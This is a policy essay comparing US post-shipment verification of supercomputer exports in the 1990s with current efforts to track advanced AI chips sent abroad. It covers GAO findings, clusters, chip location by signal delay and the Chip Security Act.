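Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project had already told a House subcommittee that Commerce's "honor" system, which relied on exporters to judge buyers, was really a "dishonor" system, because the exporter "makes more money if it closes its eyes and holds its nose" (Milhollin 1997, *Testimony*).

He was talking about screening customers before a sale, but the incentive continues afterward. An exporter that reported a violation would be accusing a customer it hoped to supply again and inviting questions about why it had vouched for that customer. Exporters were required to report possible violations immediately and could be penalized if they didn't, but the penalties were a weak deterrent if officials never looked at the evidence that would reveal a missing report.

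Milhollin argued that the Energy Department could not judge the Silicon Graphics sale to Chelyabinsk-70 impartially, because the company supplied much of the computing power for the department's nuclear stockpile program. He said department officials feared disruption if the company were barred from the program.

Exporters were still better placed than anyone else to do the daily monitoring. Their engineers were at the site, knew the machine and could tell when it was behaving oddly, while Commerce's agents had no comparable training. The Bureau of Export Administration's rules reinforced this advantage by letting only the exporter maintain the computer and see its source code.

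That is a good reason for exporters to collect the evidence, but it does not explain why officials stopped reading it. The conditions gave the US government its own right to see the logs and inspect the programs. Commerce could have asked specialists from the Energy Department's laboratories to examine a few sites each year without advance notice. Tier 3 had at most a few dozen licensed machines, so the program would have been small. Exporters would also have had more reason to report honestly if they knew their reports might be compared with the logs.

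### Why the method did not spread

Resident monitoring developed when there were very few supercomputers. In April 1987 the world had about 300 modern supercomputer installations, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan, according to a news article reposted by Sikh Heritage Education (1987). In the first year of the 1997 law, 390 computers were exported to Tier 3 countries. Auditing each of them quarterly would have required 1,560 audits a year, when officials were managing 104 visits.

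The cost per machine was an even bigger obstacle. If a resident engineer cost $150,000 a year, that would be 1 percent of the price of India's $15 million Cray. But the four Silicon Graphics servers at Chelyabinsk-70 sold for an average of $162,500, so an engineer for each would have cost nearly as much as the server every year. No exporter could have absorbed that, and few buyers would have paid it.

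The technical conditions did not suit the newer machines either. A Cray needed the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running, so the plan gave extra duties to people who would have been there anyway. Owners of many mid-range servers could upgrade them unaided, so a rule that only the exporter could open the cabinet would have made customers use a service they did not otherwise need. Johnston, writing in The Nonproliferation Review, noted that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. Stationing an engineer with each desktop would have been impractical.

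Monitoring was also easier for some types of work than others. A weather center runs much the same programs every day, so certification is manageable and an unusual job is easier to notice. Both are harder on a university server, which may run thousands of programs by hundreds of people. The 1996 list provided for universities through a review group with an expert from each department that used the machine, but every new project then needed a committee's approval.

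India accepted close supervision because it had few other ways to get a supercomputer. By the late 1990s, buyers who objected to the conditions could often avoid them by choosing a computer below 2,000 MTOPS.

The government kept the safeguard plan but made it much less demanding. BIS's standard plan after April 2006 had no resident engineers, quarterly audits or remote monitoring by the exporter. The end user's security staff checked the programs and logs. BIS kept the right to inspect at short notice and doubled the time owners had to keep records, to two years. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certification. In August 2026, exporters applying for a license to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country still had to include a plan signed by the end user, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations.

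## Did the limits and checks keep up with faster computers?

Between 1996 and 2002 the government raised the license limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries from 7,000 MTOPS to 190,000. The threshold for mandatory checks after delivery stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, by which time a single desktop processor could exceed it. Congress then let that threshold rise with the one for notices. By the spring of 2001 the duty to check, which is still law in 2026, covered only computers that already needed a license.

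### The higher limits

President Clinton announced four increases in the limits between July 1999 and January 2001, and President Bush announced another in January 2002. The table is in MTOPS and draws on figures from GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The thresholds for checks after February 2001 are inferred from a 1999 amendment that tied checks to notices.

| In force from | License limit, civilian buyers | License limit, military buyers | Threshold for checks |
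|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (from November 1997) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Mid-August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 in February, 85,000 in March |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

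Officials based several of these limits on products that manufacturers were about to sell. According to GAO, Intel expected in 1999 that servers with four of its next Xeon chips would rate 6,250 MTOPS and those with eight would rate 12,251. The limits announced that July were 6,500 and 12,300. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 was slightly above the 26,000 that officials expected from eight-processor machines in early 2001. The 190,000 limit matched a planned server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

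That last increase was based on the 32-chip server, which was not yet widely available. The President's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of the server and predicted that it would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was producing it that May, and that some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not done a formal study of foreign supply.

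### GAO's criticism of the justifications

The 1997 law required the President to justify each new notice threshold to Congress by addressing foreign supply, all militarily significant uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that the July 1999 justification left out the effect on national security and instead discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry.

The August 2000 justification had larger gaps. The 1998 Stanford study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO could find only 22 applications in the President's report. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit opened to civilian buyers. Defense officials said they had relied on the study because they lacked the resources to do their own review. They chose to report on three of its ten categories.

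The Defense Department replied that military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and that many could run on almost any machine. A full list of these uses might not have shown a natural place to set a limit. But the law also called for an assessment of what would follow if Russia or China had such machines, and the department did not provide one. The President's report said there was little danger of most Tier 3 countries putting the computers to military use, but its main source, the Stanford study, had said the government lacked the information to judge which countries could do so.

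The administration's main argument was that computers below each new limit were too widely available to control. In May 2000 testimony, GAO agreed that faster machines were spreading but said it could not test the rest of the argument, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Commerce had by then defined controllability by sales volume, the type of processor and how easily foreign users could assemble a machine, but it gave no numbers, so nobody could use the definition to tell whether a particular limit was too low.

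### When ordinary computers passed 2,000 MTOPS

A server with five of the 350-megahertz Pentium II chips on sale in 1998 fell short of the threshold for checks. Each chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS, which adds up to 2,042 for five, but the official formula discounted every chip after the first.

By October 1999, a server with just two of Intel's 550-megahertz Xeon chips exceeded the threshold for mandatory visits, with a rating of 2,383 MTOPS, according to manufacturers' estimates collected by GAO. Some single processors also exceeded it, including AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, at 2,130, and Motorola's 400-megahertz G4, at 2,469. If a company exported a desktop computer with either of these processors to a bank in Cairo, the law required American officials to visit the machine. By 2001, most new desktop computers rated between 2,000 and 6,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

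### Could officials have checked every machine?

Commerce told GAO in 1999 that making all the required checks would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that officials had supplied no analysis showing when that would happen.

A rough estimate suggests that there were not yet too many exported computers to check. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government cleared 4,092 high-performance computers for export to Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China, according to GAO. Exporters reported shipping only about a quarter of the 4,092. Even if they had shipped every machine, checking them all at William Reinsch's rate of 20 machines per six-week trip would have taken about 1,230 weeks of travel. Fourteen people could have done that in the same 21 months if the owners and their governments had let them in.

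Many more machines would have needed checks once desktop computers passed the threshold. In 2001 American companies exported $957.5 million in computers and components to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a tenth of this had been for desktop computers costing $2,000 each, all rated above 2,000 MTOPS, there would have been almost 48,000 machines to check. At Reinsch's rate, this would have taken one person about 276 years and cost between $72 million and $96 million, roughly the price of the computers. This estimate overstates the work, since an inspector could see hundreds of desktops in one office. Still, Commerce was right that a fixed threshold would become unworkable, though it had not shown that this was about to happen.

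### How Congress changed the duty to check

Congress dealt with the problem on October 5, 1999, eleven days after GAO published its exchange with Commerce. It added subsection 1213(e), in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, so that whenever the President set a new threshold for notices, the same figure would apply to post-shipment checks. In the same act, Congress directed the President to seek an agreement with China on more open inspections, including unannounced visits.

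For a while, officials still had to check computers that were well below the license limits. New license limits for civilian buyers took effect at once, but a new threshold for notices and checks took effect only after six months, which Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. The gap between the threshold and the limits was useful because computers in it shipped without a license, and Congress had passed the 1997 law so that officials could review those exports.

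Exporters no longer had to give notice of sales to Tier 3 countries after March 20, 2001, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, as posted online in October 2004. This was probably because the notice threshold had caught up with the license limit, so any computer fast enough to require notice already needed a license. If so, a Chinese research institute could now receive an 80,000-MTOPS server without a license, a notice or a required visit, even though it was several times faster than any American computer China was known to have received by 1998. Only the older rule on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile uses still applied to such a sale.

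The amendment also affected computers already delivered. Section 1213 covers every computer above the threshold exported since November 1997, so on a literal reading, each increase in the threshold ended the duty to check older computers that now fell below it. Most of the unchecked computers in China probably fell below the threshold in January 2000. Commerce apparently kept counting them, since the backlog of about 700 that it reported two years later included computers no longer fast enough to control.

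### Upgrades and clusters

The limits applied to a computer as shipped, but its owner could make it faster later. Suppose that in late 1999 a company exported a server rated at 1,283 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in China or Russia, with one Xeon chip and three empty processor slots. The sale required neither a notice nor a check because the rating was below 2,000 MTOPS. Adding three more chips would raise the rating to 4,584 MTOPS. The buyer could get them legally, because American companies could then ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users in both countries. In January 2003 the government dropped most remaining controls on general-purpose processors for civilian buyers.

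Federal agencies told GAO in 1998 that they had no evidence of illegal upgrades. This was little reassurance about clusters, because an owner could build one without breaking the rules.

A cluster is a group of separate computers joined by a network. Software divides a calculation among the computers, which exchange results. The official formula rated such computers separately, so a buyer could import many machines below the limit and link them after delivery.

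In December 2000 GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new license limit. The report included a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian facility advertised a new cluster design even though it was on Commerce's public list of buyers that posed a risk of diversion to weapons programs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that networking added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

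A cluster's total rating can overstate what it can do, however. Take a calculation that needs 100 hours on one 2,000-MTOPS computer, and suppose that 5 of those hours consist of steps that the software cannot divide. A cluster of 35 such computers has a nominal total of 70,000 MTOPS. It would finish the job in

5 + 95/35 ≈ 7.7 hours

which is 13 times faster than one computer, not 35 times. On this job the cluster does the work of a single machine of about 26,000 MTOPS, even before counting the time that the computers spend exchanging results.

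Lawrence Livermore judged that commercial clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO noted that this would be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

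The agencies drew opposite conclusions about clusters. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer, while the State Department argued the next year that clusters had made control impossible. GAO changed its emphasis in 2002, objecting that the 190,000-MTOPS limit would let countries of concern obtain machines they had struggled to build. This is compatible with its earlier position if clusters could replace large machines for many military calculations but not all. To choose a sensible limit, officials needed a list of the calculations that still required a large machine, but they never published one.

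### Proposed remedies

One proposal was to rate a computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by filling every slot. The four-slot server above would then have counted as a 4,584-MTOPS machine from the start, and the exporter would have had to give notice. Experts told GAO that owners could still install a later generation of chips or link several machines, and some doubted that companies would accept the change.

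Manufacturers could also have blocked upgrades physically, for example by selling machines with no spare slots. Customers who expected to expand would have lost a useful feature, and owners could still have connected their machines to others to form clusters. Controls on the switches and cards used in clusters would have addressed that problem directly, but this hardware was cheap, also made in other countries, and already sold around the world.

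A Defense Department official described a more promising idea, to control computers by how quickly they moved data between processor and memory. That would have singled out traditional supercomputers, such as those from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could do some military calculations that clusters could not. Industry experts put the whole market for these supercomputers at about 300 machines a year. Inspectors could have visited every one sent to a Tier 3 country, and would have concentrated on machines that were hard to replace. The department was still reviewing the idea and gave GAO no details.

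GAO listed 12 options and recommended that Commerce convene experts to compare them. Commerce and Defense said they were already studying the question, but neither supplied evidence of a comprehensive study when GAO asked for it.

By 2004 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had dealt with part of the upgrade problem by judging license applications on the system's final configuration. If a buyer already had 69,000 MTOPS and wanted to add 140,000, the exporter had to apply for 209,000, which exceeded the limit even though neither part did alone. The rule depended on the exporter knowing what the buyer already owned, and it could not control chips the buyer got elsewhere.

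### Attempts to repeal the law

Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending controls on these computers because there was no longer a meaningful measure of speed to base them on. The 1997 law prevented this, so he recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal it.

In February 2003, the Congressional Research Service reviewed Congress's options, which were to keep MTOPS, replace it, or stop controlling computer hardware. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wanted to end the hardware controls. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would work better.

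In September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a bill that would have repealed the notices and the requirement to visit every machine. The bill would instead have required Commerce to refuse licenses to any organization that turned away inspectors. This would have given buyers a reason to admit inspectors, which the 1997 law did not give them. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to delay repeal until four departments had devised another way to monitor exports. Neither version became law, and the Congressional Research Service was still describing repeal as a possibility during the 2005–2006 Congress.

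### The new measure and the law today

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new formula multiplies the number of 64-bit floating-point operations each processor can do per second by 0.9 for a vector processor (one designed to apply the same operation to a long list of numbers) or by 0.3 for any other, then adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion weighted operations per second. The 350-megahertz Pentium II would score about 0.0001.

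Congress did not rewrite the 1997 law to match, so section 1213 still refers to MTOPS. Officials have nevertheless treated the law as applying to the new measure. A 2011 rule, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, cites a report that the President sent to Congress that February. The report, which the 1997 law required, gave the reasons for a higher limit in weighted teraflops. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the job of writing such reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

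The law's place in the code makes it look as if Congress has repealed it. The U.S. Code prints sections 1211 to 1215 as a note under a section of the Export Administration Act that Congress repealed in August 2018. But the note reproduces a separate statute, which that repeal did not remove. The duty to check each computer was still there in April 2026, when a legal website last updated its copy of the U.S. Code's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*. (Both copies misdate the law to November 1998, a year late.)

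As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required exporters to report each shipment of a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country by the end of the following month, with the buyer's address, the license number and the machine's serial number. For sales to China, they also had to give the number of the Chinese end-user certificate. Inspectors would need most of these details to find a machine, but Commerce has published little since 1999 on how many machines they visit.

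## How far does the case carry over to AI chips?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. These processors are specialized for training and running AI systems, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to find out where the chips go after a sale.

In both programs, one government limits sales of commercial computing hardware, relies on sellers to judge their customers, and tries to confirm afterward where the goods went, often in buildings it has no right to enter. That makes the 1990s checks a strong candidate for the closest precedent. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) takes its models from elsewhere, including the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and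 the financial industry's checks.

Nuclear inspection is the better model for a future AI treaty, since IAEA inspectors enter sites under agreements that the host government has signed. It fits export checks less well, because the buyer's government may have agreed to very little. Favorable visits can also give false assurance. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

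### Numbers, resellers and factories

In the first year of the 1997 law, companies exported 390 computers that officials had to check, and officials checked 104 of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Chips that never left the United States need no export check, but smuggled chips alone far outnumber the high-performance computers of the 1990s. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American manufacturers shipped only 3,967 high-performance computers worldwide in the first 21 months of the 1996 rules.

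But one computer can hold several chips. If a server holds eight, the 450,000 smuggled chips would fill about 56,000 servers. An inspector could see thousands of servers in one building, so the number of buildings matters more than the number of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The smuggled chips could fill 45 sites of 10,000 chips or 450 sites of 1,000, and the smaller sites would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

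It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It located only about 3 million, or 15 percent, in specific facilities, though it looked only for large sites. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China.

Resale is the closest match between the two periods. IBM's computers reached Arzamas-16 through a Russian middleman, and Sun's server reached Changsha through a Hong Kong reseller. Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers.

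A seller's legal responsibility still depends on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for a reseller's later sales unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid the answers. Silicon Graphics had similar obligations when it sold servers to Chelyabinsk-70.

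In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). But weight is little obstacle to a buyer with a freight forwarder, and IBM's machines went to Arzamas-16 by truck.

Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a different answer on December 3, 2026, when he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed leaks in a "complicated and vast" supply chain. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements could be true, since a company can meet the knowledge standard while a reseller's customer breaks the law.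 Caro argued that Nvidia had built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips ended up. Gary Milhollin made a similar complaint about computer makers in 1997.

The sums are much larger now than in the 1990s, when IBM's subsidiary sold Arzamas-16 about $2.1 million worth of computers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

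The biggest advantage officials have today over those in the 1990s is that so few companies can manufacture AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a data center. Officials in the 1990s could not have tracked Intel's processors this way, because the same chips went into office computers. But tracking from the factory does not locate chips that have already been smuggled, and it depends on accurate reports of later sales.

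### Aging limits, pooled chips and remote users

Any limit on AI chips will become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. In December 2026 the government was still allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and Congress was considering a ban of at least 18 months on sales of the next generation, Blackwell (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A limit based on product generations is easier to understand than the old formula, but officials will have to reconsider it when newer chips make Blackwell ordinary. For one of their methods, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reassessing the threshold periodically or tying it to the amount of computing power produced each year. A similar provision in the 1997 law could have kept desktop computers below the threshold for checks.

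Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the computing power needed for a dangerous AI capability may fall over time. Officials would then have to lower the threshold while ordinary chips were getting faster, which would bring more owners and smaller sites under the rules. Export officials in the 1990s did not have this problem in the same form.

In the 1990s, buyers could get around the limits by linking machines together, which is the normal way to use AI chips. AI companies design their programs and data centers so that thousands of chips can work together. The speed of one chip is therefore a poor measure of what its owner can do, and a useful limit also has to account for how many chips a buyer has. Even then, a buyer could split its orders among several companies or its work among several cloud providers.

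Remote use was once one item on an inspector's checklist and is now an industry. A cloud provider can own chips in one country and rent them to a customer in another. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An inspector at such a data center could find every chip in place and record a favorable result even if Chinese developers were using the chips remotely.

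That rental could also be lawful. As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. BIS could restrict that access through conditions on a chip export license, and American citizens and companies could need a license to help train AI models for certain weapons or military intelligence uses. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote use more directly.

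### Whose consent would inspectors need?

In the 1990s, inspectors most needed China's consent. Many AI chip checks would take place in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which Avellar and Grunewald identify as having a high risk of diversion. Their governments probably have less reason than China's to protect a buyer that smuggles chips into China, but they could still refuse to let American officials search private companies' buildings.

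When the United States licenses chips to China itself, it faces the same problem it had with computers in the 1990s, because inspectors can see the chips there only if Beijing agrees. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports documents showing that the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. BIS has more leverage than it had in 1998, because its 2022 rule allows it to restrict sales to a company whose government blocks a check. But that leverage is weaker if the company already has the chips it needs or can rent more abroad.

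### Official checks and private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. They think the Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request of $450 million for the agency would not fully solve the problem. At the fiscal 2024 rate of 174 checks a year in China and Hong Kong, inspectors would need more than two and a half years to visit 450 small data centers once, even if they did nothing else, knew every address and could get in.

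Meanwhile, BIS is taking on more work. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that Commerce issued a rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in the AI chip controls. Nash reported that Commerce had also restricted seven Asian companies and that federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips.

In March 2026, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS accredit private audit firms to inspect data centers and review exporters' records, much as other regulators rely on outside auditors. Such a system, which does not yet exist, could increase the number of visits without a matching increase in government staff. Auditors who work in a country might also know its companies and business records better than an agent on a two-week trip.

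The safeguard plans of the 1990s also allowed for outside auditors, but officials stopped reading the records. Private auditors could produce far more reports than BIS can read, so Avellar and Grunewald propose an online system that would check documents automatically and leave high-risk cases to BIS officers. Auditors would also need to fear losing their accreditation more than losing a client.

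### Ten proposed methods

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that they think the government could put in place in about a year. The table gives their effectiveness ratings and matches each method to a failure of the 1990s.

| Method | How it would work | Rating | Failure it would address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Exporters gave incomplete end-user information or listed the use as "resale" |
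| On-site inspections | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | High | Officials never saw most of the computers, and later passed some other goods unseen |
| Remote video inspections | Fixed cameras show the chips to an auditor elsewhere | Medium | A visit covered only one day |
| Video walkthroughs | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor directs | Medium | Agents had to travel from the United States, and unchecked machines accumulated |
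| Random return requests | The owner ships a chosen chip to an American office at short notice | High | Governments refused entry, and owners knew when visitors were coming |
| Location by signal delay | The time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be | High | An owner could move a computer after a visit |
| Stricter customer checks | The seller investigates who owns and controls a risky buyer | Medium | Silicon Graphics did not identify a nuclear weapons laboratory |
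| Audits of customer checks | An auditor confirms that the seller made the required inquiries | Medium | In 1996 and 1997 exporters judged buyers without outside review |
| Line-of-business checks | An auditor compares the declared use with the buyer's actual business | Low | Buyers gave broad purposes, such as education and research |
| Audits of computing use | A cloud provider reports how much computing each customer used | Medium | Officials stopped reading usage logs and could learn little about remote users |

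The two researchers based their ratings on judgment, not tests. They count a method as highly effective if state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and smuggling brokers would find it hard to evade. Unlike the 1997 law, which treated every machine alike, their approach would combine the methods, with automatic location checks running all the time and inspectors visiting when something looked wrong.

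On-site inspection still depends on what the inspector can recognize. In a 2026 indictment of three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege a scheme to deceive inspectors about equipment already shipped to China. The high rating therefore assumes better-prepared inspectors than the agents in GAO's 2004 review.

Random return requests are the most original of the ten. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that had been moved to another country would be hard to retrieve in time. Inspectors would not have to enter a private building, and the owner could not pass the check by preparing one room for their visit.

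Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips in Malaysia and secretly sent 500 of them, or 5 percent, to China. If BIS asks for 60 chosen at random, it has about a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip, by the same arithmetic as for sampling a computer's jobs. The requests would cover 0.6 percent of the company's chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 similar chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults, so pulling a few chips out of servers is already routine.

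BIS would first need a registry of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a substitute chip. A host government could also forbid the owner to comply. A refusal would then be clear within two days, whereas under its 1998 conditions China could decline a visit by letting a six-month deadline pass.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Signal delay can be used to locate a chip without an inspector. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old reply.

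The delay limits the chip's distance because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip must be within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away and the mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in either place. Its true distance is probably much less than 1,500 kilometers, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its answer. These delays only slow the reply, so they cannot make a distant chip look close.

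A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection or almost anywhere in China. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centers they check, and closer still near a border, since ruling out a place 150 kilometers away requires a reply in less than a millisecond.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the higher figure, the landmarks would cost $12.50 per chip each year if they covered a million chips. In 1998, a single visit cost $1,500 to $2,000 for each computer checked, whereas a landmark could query a chip every hour.

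Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, but it works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot track one in a warehouse or on a truck. The IBM computers went to Arzamas-16 at that stage, before any declared user had installed them. But if a registered chip never reported from its declared address, officials would at least know which sale to investigate.

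Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a capable adversary could interfere with the network or take control of a landmark. They recommend dense networks of landmarks and a registry of declared locations to make this harder. Without those measures, their high rating seems generous if the adversary is state-backed.

### What the chip computes

Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip was doing. In 1998, Energy Department officials made a similar point about visits to exported computers. Cloud rental makes the problem worse because the chip's owner may not know what it is being used for either.

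Cloud providers do know how much computing they sell. For an audit, Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. If a customer rents 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, the total is

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 10^24 operations

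An auditor could compare a customer's total computing use with a legal limit or with the customer's declared business. A small biology laboratory with a large total, for example, would need to explain it. But the auditor could not tell from the total alone whether the customer had trained a translation program or simulated a weapon. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not take exceptional amounts of computing. Some nuclear weapons work in the 1990s did not take exceptional amounts either.

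Koopmanschap and Barten consider much closer supervision, under an international agreement instead of export controls. Every covered chip would be in a monitored facility to which inspectors had continuing access. Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show activity, and inspectors could rerun a declared program to check that it gave the same result. This is closer to the safeguard plans for the Cray supercomputers than to the visits of 1998.

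They judge the arrangement technically sufficient but do not assess its legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which did the most to limit monitoring in the 1990s. The commercial problem may be smaller today. If a data center had 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $300 million. A resident engineer paid $150,000 a year would cost 0.05 percent of that, compared with 1 percent of the price of India's Cray. Close monitoring may therefore be affordable again at the largest sites, although not at hundreds of small ones.

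### The Chip Security Act and the objections

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to detect diversion. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip bills Congress was considering adding to the annual defense bill. Scott endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defense bill, which still had to pass.

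The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the means, such as inspections, statements by companies, or a signal from the chip when it goes online. If Commerce chose company statements, BIS would again be relying on exporters and buyers, as it did in 1996.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" instead of random, which could give owners time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the experience of the 1990s supports the point. The bill does improve on the 1997 law in one way, because a signal from the chip would not depend on a visit. The 1997 law ordered officials to visit every computer but gave them no way to get in.

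In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The software could indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Customers choose whether to use the software, and a customer planning to resell its chips in China would have no reason to turn it on.

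The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his account. The H100 prototype supports Foster's view that engineers can build the basic system. The association's "untested" objection is stronger, since measuring a few chips' locations is much easier than running a system that smugglers are trying to defeat. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

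The industry also fears losing exports. Three companies that develop location technology replied in a letter to Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC News. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill. In 2004, American officials offered China more flexible licensing in return for access to inspect, which gives the companies' argument some support. The argument would be more convincing if the bill promised faster approvals for buyers whose chips reported their location.

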